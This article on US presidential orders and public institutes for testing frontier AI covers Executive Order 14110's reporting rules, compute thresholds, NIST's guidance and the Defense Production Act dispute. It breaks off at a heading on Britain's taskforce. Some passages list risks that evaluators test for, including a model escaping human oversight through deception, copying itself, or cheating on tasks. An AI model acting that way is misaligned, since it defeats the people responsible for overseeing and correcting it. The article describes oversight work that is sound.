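# Executive orders and national institutions for AI safety evaluation and testing

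## What presidential orders and testing institutes can do

In government evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), public bodies test advanced AI models to learn what the models can do, how they behave and how well the protections against misuse work. Most of this testing concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. A few companies build these models, and until 2023 they did nearly all the testing themselves. Britain and the United States announced public testing institutes in November 2023, and Japan, Canada, South Korea and several other countries followed.

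British ministers could set up their institute inside a government department on their own authority. In the United States, presidents have directed AI testing through executive orders and related instruments. The legal limits of those instruments largely explain why American testing has depended on companies' consent and why its rules have changed when a new president took office.

### The reach of an executive order

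An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. The Constitution doesn't mention such orders, and no statute grants a general power to issue them, but presidents have done so since George Washington asked the heads of his departments for an account of their affairs. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a legal guide for members of Congress, treats the power as inherent in the office. To have the force of law, however, an order must draw either on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution, such as command of the armed forces, or on a power that Congress has delegated by statute.

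A president has a great deal of room to direct the executive branch, and can tell an agency to study a problem, publish guidance or finish a job by a certain date. In *Executive Order 13859* (2019), for instance, President Donald Trump gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the Commerce Department, 180 days to plan the government's part in writing technical standards for AI.

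A president generally needs a statute to impose a duty on a private company. One such statute is the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents give priority to defence-related contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities. Donald Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic. Joe Biden relied on it in *Executive Order 14110* (2023) to demand reports from developers of the most powerful models.

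The classic case of a president exceeding his powers dates from 1952, when Harry Truman ordered the Commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them producing through a strike during the Korean War. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court struck the order down because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. Courts now rely mostly on a three-part scheme that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion in that case. Richards explains that a president's claim to power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, which Jackson called a "zone of twilight", the outcome depends heavily on circumstances.

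If a president forbade companies to release any model the government had not tested, without a statute authorizing the order, it would invite comparison with Truman's 1952 order seizing the steel mills. A president who cited national security would be repeating an argument the Supreme Court rejected in that case. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) avoids this problem by relying on voluntary cooperation. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, says the order calls on developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access.

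The second limit is money, because Congress controls spending. Trump ordered agencies to withhold federal grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their help with immigration enforcement. A federal appeals court held that his power was at its "lowest ebb" because Congress had not delegated the authority to attach that condition. Congress can also refuse to fund an order. As late as 2009, spending laws denied funds for a legal unit that President Franklin Roosevelt had ordered in 1943. Most orders end by making everything in them "subject to the availability of appropriations". An order can therefore assign a testing programme to an agency, but the agency has to pay for staff and computers from its existing budget until Congress provides more money.

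Executive orders usually also end with a statement that they create no right anyone can enforce against the government. If an agency misses an order's deadline for publishing a test method, for example, a citizen cannot sue under the order. Courts can still review what an agency does to carry out an order and set that action aside if it conflicts with a statute.

Finally, an executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but a successor can revoke it immediately without consulting anybody. Richards traces a rule about telling contractors' employees that they need not join a union through four presidents. George H. W. Bush introduced it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001 and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. The same has happened with AI policy. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of the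 federal code, records that Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Congress can prevent such reversals by writing an order's terms into a statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia. An office that an agency runs under its own statutory powers does not close automatically when the order behind it is revoked, though the new president may well redirect it.

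An order from September 2026 is an unusually simple example of what presidential orders can and cannot do. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump ordered that "super intelligence" replace "artificial intelligence" as the official term. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, adds that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. NIST began to rewrite its web pages, but in December Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still using the old term. Companies and newspapers may use whichever term they like, and "artificial intelligence" remains the term in the federal code until Congress changes it.

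### Memoranda, statutes and voluntary commitments

Presidents also issue national security memoranda, whose name changes from one administration to the next. Justice Department lawyers have concluded that a presidential directive's title does not change its legal effect. In practice, the difference is publicity. With some exceptions, an executive order must appear in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal. In the Federation of American Scientists' *What’s the Difference Between an Executive Order and a Directive?* (2013), Harold Relyea, a longtime specialist at the Congressional Research Service, points out that a directive is exempt from this requirement and so "can more readily be 'born classified'". The Federation's *National Security and LGBTQI+ Rights* estimates that about half of national security directives are secret when issued. Congress does not consistently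 receive copies. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) notes that years or decades may pass before the government declassifies them, if it ever does.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in defence and intelligence, is a recent example. Trump addressed it to fifteen officials, including the secretaries of war and energy and the director of national intelligence, but not the secretary of commerce, whose department contains NIST. The main text is public, but it provides for a classified annex within 90 days, so outsiders can read only part of the policy. NSPM-11 also rescinds the previous administration's memorandum on the same subject, which shows that these documents are no more durable than executive orders.

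A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes again over a veto. Unlike the other instruments, it can place duties on companies, attach penalties and provide money. The weakest instrument is the voluntary commitment, a public promise by a company. In September 2026, six AI companies signed one at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the bargain as "police yourselves". A company that breaks such a promise risks embarrassment. It may also face a consumer protection case if it misled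 its customers, but that case would rest on an older statute, and the promise itself adds no penalty.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Public? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | President | Federal agencies; companies only through a power the president already holds | Nearly always | Any later president revokes it, a court strikes it down, or Congress overrides it where its authority came from a statute |
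| National security memorandum | President | The officials it addresses and their agencies | Often not | A president rescinds or replaces it |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Anyone it covers, including companies | Yes | Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often at a government's request | Nobody, as a matter of law | Usually | The company stops keeping it |

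### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Each of these needs its own tests, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions. To measure a capability, evaluators might give a model a hundred computer security puzzles and count how many it solves. To study behaviour, they might set it a task on which cheating would be easy and see how often it cheats. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers, and evaluators test them by trying to get that help anyway. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the refusal is evidence about its safeguards, and the model may still be capable of explaining it.

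Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. The term comes from military exercises, in which a red team plays the enemy. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. Red-teamers adapt to the model's answers and follow up on anything that looks weak, which a fixed set of questions can't do. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failing to find one may only mean that the attackers ran out of time or ideas.

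Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model before its developer releases it, while the developer can still fix a fault, add a safeguard or postpone the launch. After release, the developer has fewer options, and it cannot recall copies of a model it has published for download. But a test before release covers only the version the evaluators saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer updates the model or the software around it and people find new uses for it. The paper also points out that a model can do harm before release, while only the company's own staff are using it.

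A technical standard is an agreed specification of how to build, describe or measure something. An AI standard might specify how to run a security test and report the findings, so that two laboratories testing the same model produce comparable results. Most standards are voluntary, but a law, a regulator or a purchase contract can require people to follow them.

### NIST, regulators and private evaluators

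Congress founded NIST in 1901 because poor measurement was handicapping American manufacturers. The country's measurement infrastructure lagged behind those of Britain and Germany, according to the online Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG). The agency's work has remained close to that purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)* lists collecting reference data and asking manufacturers to take part in voluntary product standards among the agency's legal authorities. NIST's *Artificial intelligence* calls the agency's mission "nonregulatory" and stresses cooperation with companies that adopt its work by choice.

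This made NIST a natural home for AI testing. The main difficulty in evaluating AI is measurement, since nobody had settled how to quantify, for example, a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. NIST already had scientists, working relations with industry and, from 2019 onwards, a series of instructions about AI from the president and Congress. A unit inside an existing agency could also start work without a new statute. Companies may find it easier to show an unreleased product to an agency that cannot fine them. The drawback is that such an agency cannot require them to do so. NIST's current overview page, *Super intelligence*, lists testing frontier models among the agency's tasks and still describes its guidelines and standards as voluntary. It calls the testing centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its newest name. The centre began as the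 US AI Safety Institute and was known for most of 2025 and 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe and effective. The European Union's AI Office can demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose AI models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. NIST's testing centre has none of these powers. If its staff find that a model has a dangerous capability, they can tell the developer, warn other parts of government and perhaps publish their findings. The company still decides whether to release the model, unless another authority has the power to intervene.

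Private evaluators, such as the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, run many of the same kinds of test. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. When a developer gives evaluators further access, it is usually under a one-off contract whose terms outsiders rarely see, and the developer can influence the assessment's timing, its scope and what the evaluators publish. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four assurance levels. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

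They would rather build up a profession of private auditors than rely entirely on governments, which may lack the expertise, staff or speed. Several of the authors work at organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have some stake in the answer, although they are also critical of private auditing. Unlike a private auditor, a public institute need not depend on fees from the companies it examines, and its staff can work with classified material, for example on nuclear weapons, that most private evaluators are not allowed to see. But an institute without statutory powers also has to negotiate access, and a developer that dislikes the terms can decline.

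### American policy up to July 2023

Before 2023 the federal government focused mainly on AI research and its own use of AI. Trump issued Executive Order 13859 in February 2019 to keep the United States ahead in AI. He told research agencies to treat AI as a budget priority, without giving them new money, and asked for fewer barriers to "safe testing and deployment". In August 2019 NIST delivered the standards plan that the order called for. The order did not provide for government tests of companies' models, and it defined artificial intelligence as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", a definition poorly suited to regulating AI outside the government.

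Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020, addressed the government's own use of AI. It set nine principles for civilian agencies, including that their AI be lawful, accurate, secure and open to monitoring, and required the agencies to publish inventories of how they used it. The principles did not cover defence or intelligence systems, or products that companies sold to the public.

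At almost the same time, Congress put the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 into the annual defence bill, which became law on 1 January 2021 when the Senate completed the override of Trump's veto. The Act defined AI as, roughly, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. NSPM-11 still uses this definition. The Act also told NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. Because that instruction came from Congress, no later president could cancel it by executive order.

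NIST published the result, the AI Risk Management Framework, on 26 January 2023, after several drafts and comments from hundreds of interested parties, as Morrison Foerster's *NIST Releases Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) recounts. NIST offered it as guidance for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. It sorts the work into four functions, which Jones Day's *NIST Releases AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) summarises:

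- **Govern** covers the structures, processes and teams that make an organisation pay attention to risk.
- **Map** means identifying the risks of a particular system and what contributes to them.
- **Measure** means analysing, benchmarking and monitoring those risks.
- **Manage** means regularly committing resources to the risks that the organisation has mapped and measured.

The framework covers testing under Measure, where NIST advises organisations to test systems before deployment and regularly afterwards. Each organisation decides how much risk to accept, so one company could follow the framework conscientiously and still release a model that another equally conscientious company would hold back. NIST also wrote it for all kinds of AI, from loan scoring to medical imaging, and it contained no specific test for a frontier model's ability to assist with a weapon or a cyberattack.

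On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first was to have both their own staff and outside experts red-team new models before release, looking at misuse, effects on society and national security risks such as biological and cyber attacks. The companies also agreed to report publicly on the capabilities and limits of significant new models, including the safety evaluations they had run. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, and the companies intended to follow them until regulation covering much the same issues came into force.

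This was the first time the leading American developers had jointly promised the White House that outsiders would test their models before release. The text did not name the outsiders, set minimum requirements for the tests, or specify what should happen if a model did badly. No American government body yet existed to do this testing, though a British government taskforce was already recruiting people for it.

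## Executive Order 14110 and its testing requirements, October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 three months after seven AI companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their models. The July commitments had left the test methods to the companies. The order directed NIST to develop test methods and the Commerce Department to require developers to report the results of their own tests.

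The order is dated 30 October 2023. *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024) puts it at just under 20,000 words, longer than any other executive order except two that set out the manual for military courts-martial. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission and a critic of the order, counted 136 deliverables, including 17 reports, 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations. Many of these deliverables concern immigration, hiring, civil rights or the government's own use of AI. Section 4 contains the provisions on testing dangerous capabilities.

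### Dual-use foundation models

Section 4 is mainly about what the order calls a "dual-use foundation model". The definition in the White House text has several parts. Developers train such a model on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means that the model learns by predicting parts of the data and needs no human labels. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and people can use it for many purposes. It also performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

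- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, across a wide range of targets
- escaping human control or oversight through deception or concealment

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop customers from using the dangerous ability. This is sensible because someone who steals a model may be able to remove its safeguards. But a definition based on capability is hard to apply in advance, because a company can't test a model it hasn't built. In 2023 there was also no agreement on which tests would show that a finished model qualified. The order therefore paired the definition with a temporary measure, the amount of computing power used in training, which a company could calculate before training began.

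### The guidelines and test methods NIST had to write

Biden gave the secretary of commerce, acting through the director of NIST, until 26 July 2024 (270 days) to produce guidelines for safe and secure AI. One document would adapt NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. Another would add AI to NIST's framework for writing secure software. NIST also had to start work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, focusing on those that could cause harm, such as in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

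A separate clause required NIST to set out procedures for developers, especially those of dual-use foundation models, to red-team their own systems. The clause excluded AI used as a component of national security systems. NIST was also to help make testing environments available, together with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation.

The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, had a more direct role in testing. It had the same 270 days to plan its own evaluation tools and testbeds and, as far as the law and its budget allowed, to carry out the plan. At a minimum, the tools had to check whether a model could produce outputs that posed nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threats. Biden also asked for tools that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of current systems, so that the tests would still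 be useful for the next models.

### Reports from developers and owners of computing clusters

Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring information from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or showed an intent to do so. For this Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. A company had to report:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers
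- who owned and held the model's weights, which are its trained parameters, and how the company guarded them
- how the model had performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, and what the company had done to improve the results or strengthen security

Until NIST wrote that guidance, the order required a company to report the results of any red-teaming it had done on four risks: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model copying or spreading itself.

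The interim rule covered only tests that a company had chosen to run. A developer that had never tested its model's knowledge of biology would have had nothing to report on that subject. Section 4.2 also did not set a standard that models had to pass or require government approval before a model's release. It gave officials information about the most powerful models, but they would have needed some other legal authority to act on it.

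The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster is a group of machines linked closely enough to train a model together. These reports could alert the government to a company that had the hardware for a very large model before the company announced any plan to train one.

### Duties for cloud providers

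A foreign developer could train a model without owning a cluster by renting American computers over the internet. Biden dealt with this under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, relying on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama had declared in 2015. Commerce had 90 days to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report the training run and the customer's name whenever a foreign customer paid to train a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks.

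Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to give their supplier the same information, and the supplier would have to stop doing business with any that refused. Commerce also had 180 days to propose rules on how resellers verified the identity of foreign customers. The records would include customers' names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and the IP addresses from which they used their accounts. Commerce could exempt a provider for particular resellers or types of account, for instance if the reseller followed good security practices.

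The order directed Commerce only to propose these regulations, so cloud companies would have no obligations under them until the department had considered public comments and issued final rules.

### The thresholds and a worked example

The thresholds count computing power in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Commerce was to write its own technical conditions and update them regularly. Until it did, the following applied:

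| What a company had to report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A model of any kind | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second |

A common rule of thumb says how large a model of 10^26 operations would be:

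training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so this rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* cites OpenAI's own figure of 3.14 × 10^23, about 1/318 of the general threshold.

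A model with one trillion (10^12) parameters would reach the threshold after training on roughly 17 trillion tokens, since 10^26 divided by 6 × 10^12 is about 1.67 × 10^13. A model with a tenth as many parameters would need ten times as many tokens. Morrison Foerster cites a report in *Time* that officials chose the threshold to exclude the models of 2023 and cover the next generation.

A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed. Real clusters are slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of the maximum speed, the same run would take 29 days.

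The method of counting operations makes a large difference. Morrison Foerster estimated that the cluster threshold corresponded to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each running at 1,979 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's figure for that speed assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips some of the arithmetic. When Commerce proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024), it told companies to leave sparsity out, which halves the chip's rated speed and raises the number of chips to about 100,000. Commerce also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. A company that counted the pair as one could have reported the trillion-parameter run above at half its size.

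The compute threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower than the general one. A training run the size of GPT-3's would reach three times that threshold if its data were mostly genetic sequences.

### Infrastructure, biological weapons and DNA orders

Section 4 also gave agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies, 90 days to assess how AI could make their sectors more vulnerable to failures or attacks, and required them to repeat the assessment every year. The Department of Homeland Security then had to incorporate NIST's risk framework into safety guidelines for infrastructure operators. Within 240 days of those guidelines, the president's national security adviser and budget director were to coordinate steps to make suitable parts of them mandatory. This was one of the few parts of the order that provided a way to turn voluntary guidance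 into binding rules, although each agency would still have needed its own legal authority to impose them.

The order gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The department had to consult AI laboratories and outside evaluators, and its report to the president had to recommend ways to oversee the relevant models, including safety evaluations. The order also required the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

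The order also covered purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA, which a person with a harmful genetic design may need to make a biological weapon. It gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 180 days to create a framework for screening customers and the sequences they order. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require their grant recipients to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. Such screening could stop a dangerous purchase regardless of which AI model, if any, had helped the customer. Homeland Security had to design stress tests for the suppliers' screening systems.

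### The division of labour and the White House AI Council

The main tasks in section 4 and their deadlines were:

| Department or office | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Require reports from developers and cluster owners | 28 January 2024 |
| Commerce | Propose reporting by cloud providers on foreign training runs | 28 January 2024 |
| Infrastructure agencies and regulators | Assess AI risks in their sectors | 28 January 2024, then yearly |
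| Defense | Commission a biosecurity study | 27 February 2024 |
| Treasury | Publish a report on AI and cybersecurity in finance | 28 March 2024 |
| Homeland Security | Evaluate AI's potential to aid weapons development; write infrastructure guidelines | 27 April 2024 |
| Defense and Homeland Security | Test AI as a tool for finding flaws in government software | 27 April 2024; results by 26 July |
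| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Create the DNA screening framework | 27 April 2024 |
| Commerce, through NIST | Publish guidelines on safe development and red-teaming | 26 July 2024 |
| Energy | Plan and develop evaluation tools and testbeds | 26 July 2024 |
| Commerce | Report on models whose weights anyone can download | 26 July 2024 |
| National security adviser and deputy chief of staff for policy | Submit a draft national security memorandum on AI | 26 July 2024 |

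The Commerce Department had the most to do under the order. NIST wrote the guidance, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, collected the companies' reports. A developer could therefore discuss test methods with NIST while sending its required disclosures to another office.

Biden created the White House AI Council within the Executive Office of the President to coordinate agencies and see that they carried out the order's policies on time. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, chaired it and could add members and form smaller groups. Its 28 other named members included most of the cabinet, the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the heads of the White House's science and budget offices. The order gave the council no budget for testing and left each agency's legal powers unchanged, so its influence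 came mainly from being close to the president. Norman-Diamond (2024) reported that Reed convened it on 29 January 2024, the day after the first big deadline, to review what the agencies had done.

### What the agencies delivered

Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024) reported that at that January meeting the White House announced that agencies had completed every task due within 90 days. Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024) gives the administration's total as more than two dozen actions. The administration was assessing its own performance, and a completed action could be modest. Orrick's *White House provides three-month update on its AI executive order* (2024) notes that the completed action for the cloud provisions was a draft rule. This met Commerce's deadline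 because Biden had asked only for a proposal, but the rule was still a proposal when he left office a year later.

The developer reports began on time. The Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as building or planning dual-use foundation models. According to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the same day at Stanford's Hoover Institution that the department would require companies to report "every time they train a new large language model" and to share their safety data. Her description was broader than the order, whose threshold would have left out most new language models.

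In October 2024, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) confirmed that companies had reported red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters to the department. It did not name the companies or describe the results. The Defense Production Act keeps such submissions confidential unless the president finds that withholding them would harm national defence. Outsiders therefore know that the government received safety information, but cannot judge how good it was or whether officials acted on it.

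The order called for "ongoing" information, which a single survey could not provide. On 11 September 2024 the Bureau proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register. Every quarter, a company would report any training run or cluster above the thresholds that was under way or planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that dropped below the thresholds could stop reporting after confirming for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing new to report.

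The proposal kept the figure of 10^26 operations. The earlier definition of a cluster covered only machines in a single data centre, so an owner could have avoided reporting by spreading them over several buildings. The proposal removed that condition and raised the minimum connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Biological models would have had a separate survey. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as unfinished in November 2024. Commerce never finalised it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

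NIST met its main deadline on 26 July 2024, when it published the final version of its generative AI profile, the companion to the AI Risk Management Framework. The profile describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including easier access to information about weapons, false statements that a model presents confidently, and leaks of personal data. It suggests just over 200 actions, arranged under the framework's four functions. An organisation could use the profile as a checklist when planning tests, but, like the framework, it sets no limit on how much risk to accept. NIST released the companion on secure software the same day, along with Dioptra, a software tool for measuring how well a model withstands attacks.

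*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from NIST's new US AI Safety Institute, was the guidance closest to the order's concern with dangerous models. It sets out seven objectives for developers. They should anticipate a model's potential misuse before building it, plan how to manage that risk, and protect the model from theft. They should then measure the risk, release the model only once the risk is under control, watch for misuse afterwards, and tell the public what they have done. Unlike the generative AI profile, this guidance makes test results relevant to whether a developer should release a particular model.

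However, the institute did not finish the misuse guidance before Biden left office. It published a draft for comment and issued a second draft in January 2025, days before his term ended. The delay also affected the reporting system, because section 4.2 relied on NIST's guidance to determine which red-team results companies should report. When the Bureau explained its proposed rule in September 2024, it was still using the order's interim list of risks.

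Commerce also published its report on models with downloadable weights and sent the White House a study of methods for labelling and detecting AI-generated content. In October 2024, Biden issued the national security memorandum, which made the US AI Safety Institute the centre of the government's testing of advanced models. The executive order had not given that role to any single body.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

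Critics attacked the reporting requirement as soon as it took effect. Within a week of the survey, 20 state attorneys general, including Utah's Sean Reyes, wrote to Raimondo that the Defense Production Act allows a president to order the production of materials for defence, but not to supervise the development of a new technology. In March 2024 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability held a hearing titled *White House Overreach on AI*. Its chairwoman, Nancy Mace, asked what the reports had "to do with defense production" and said this use of the Act appeared to be illegal.

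Chilson gave the fullest version of the argument there. Presidents normally use the Act to give government orders priority or to pay for new factories. Biden was using it to obtain confidential documents from companies that might have no government contract, and the new burden would, if anything, discourage them from building large models. Chilson also argued that the Act is an emergency power and that the order identified no emergency. Congress was considering dozens of AI bills at the time, and Chilson thought the president could not pre-empt its decision with a general reference to an old statute.

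The government's reply relies on a different part of the Act, section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as needed to administer the law, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The order did not cite this section, which made the critics' case easier, but the Bureau's September 2024 proposal did. The Bureau argued that makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and cyber defences already use AI and will want to build the most capable models into their products. It said the government therefore needs to know which companies can make such models, whether the models are reliable and secure, and what an enemy might do with them.

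LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memorandum, calls the objections about production and emergencies "legally dubious". The Act's text supports that view. The passage of section 705 that the Bureau quotes does not mention an emergency. Congress has also widened the Act's definition of national defence over the years, as the Congressional Research Service's *Mission Critical* notes, and it now covers homeland security and critical infrastructure protection. Chilson's point about Congress adds little, because it also depends on whether section 705 covers the reports. If it does, Congress has already authorised them, and the president's power is at its strongest under Justice Jackson's scheme. If it does not, no other statute supported the requirement.

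The critics had a stronger argument about how long the obligation would last. Mace pointed out that AI is not going away, so the new powers had "no logical sunset". LawAI rejects the broader objections but agrees that open-ended reporting is unusual. Earlier surveys under section 705 recorded the state of an industry at one time, and the Bureau had last surveyed AI in 1994. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that collecting such data in peacetime would intrude on American businesses. The Bureau planned to release companies after seven quarters without reportable activity, but a leading developer would have had to keep reporting for as long as it trained large models.

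Mace also cited a warning by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that a government file on the country's largest AI clusters would be a target list for foreign hackers. The confidentiality rules forbid officials to publish the information, but they can't prevent a breach. The Bureau acknowledged that the data was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

Supporters thought the requirement was modest given the stakes. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, said companies were running "giant experiments" with almost no outside oversight. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn US Government* quotes his view that reporting was an important step but that much more was needed, preferably from Congress. At the House hearing, Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior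 Democrat, defended the order and said Congress had more work to do.

No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order. It arose again in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make the AI company Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, says Hegseth was probably invoking Title I, which can compel a company to accept and perform contracts, whereas Biden had used only the information-gathering powers in Title VII. Rozenshtein thinks Biden's use of the Act makes it harder to argue that it does not cover AI at all, but doesn't show that every demand under it is lawful. A power to demand reports is also narrower than a power to require testing before release, and a later analysis in Lawfare found it unclear whether a president could order that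 kind of vetting.

### The dispute over computing power

The other main objection was to the use of computing thresholds, which Omaar (2024) criticised in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a research organisation.

Training compute measures the computation used to train a model, but the model's danger depends on what it can do. Two models trained with the same number of operations may have very different abilities if one learned mostly from computer code and the other from novels. The order's drafters accepted this when they set a far lower threshold for biological data. Better training methods also let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing power, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models. Morrison Foerster also expected some companies to avoid the requirements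 by building models and clusters just under the limits, as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just below American export restrictions.

One argument for the thresholds is that the government needs a measure like computing power if it wants advance notice of a training run, because a company knows roughly how much it will use months before it has a model to test. Computing power is also expensive, so the reporting requirements exclude small companies and most universities. The developer of a harmless model that exceeded a threshold would only have had to file reports. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all of them large, exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, and that the reports would take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

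That is a good answer to the complaint that the thresholds would catch harmless models, but a much weaker answer to the complaint that they would miss dangerous ones. The Bureau wrote that the general threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". If one of those models could have helped somebody make a weapon, its developer would not have had to report it on the basis of training compute. The proposed rule narrowed this gap slightly by counting later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide the model. It did not say whether a company had to add up several smaller runs on the same model.

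Biden's order partly addressed the problem by requiring Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly, but the department kept the 10^26 threshold in the only revision it proposed. The threshold would have worked better as a first filter, with officials then using capability tests to decide which models needed closer attention. That would have required tests that officials trusted, which NIST and its new institute were only beginning to develop in 2024. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in 2026, instead used a classified threshold based on a model's cybersecurity capabilities.

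## The founding of the British and American institutes, 2023 to 2024

Officials could make little use of tests for dangerous capabilities unless the government employed people who could design and run them. At the start of 2023, neither Britain nor the United States had a team to do this. By the end of 2024, each had an institute with a director, a budget and early access to some companies' unreleased models, though neither institute had been established by legislation.

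### Britain's taskforce

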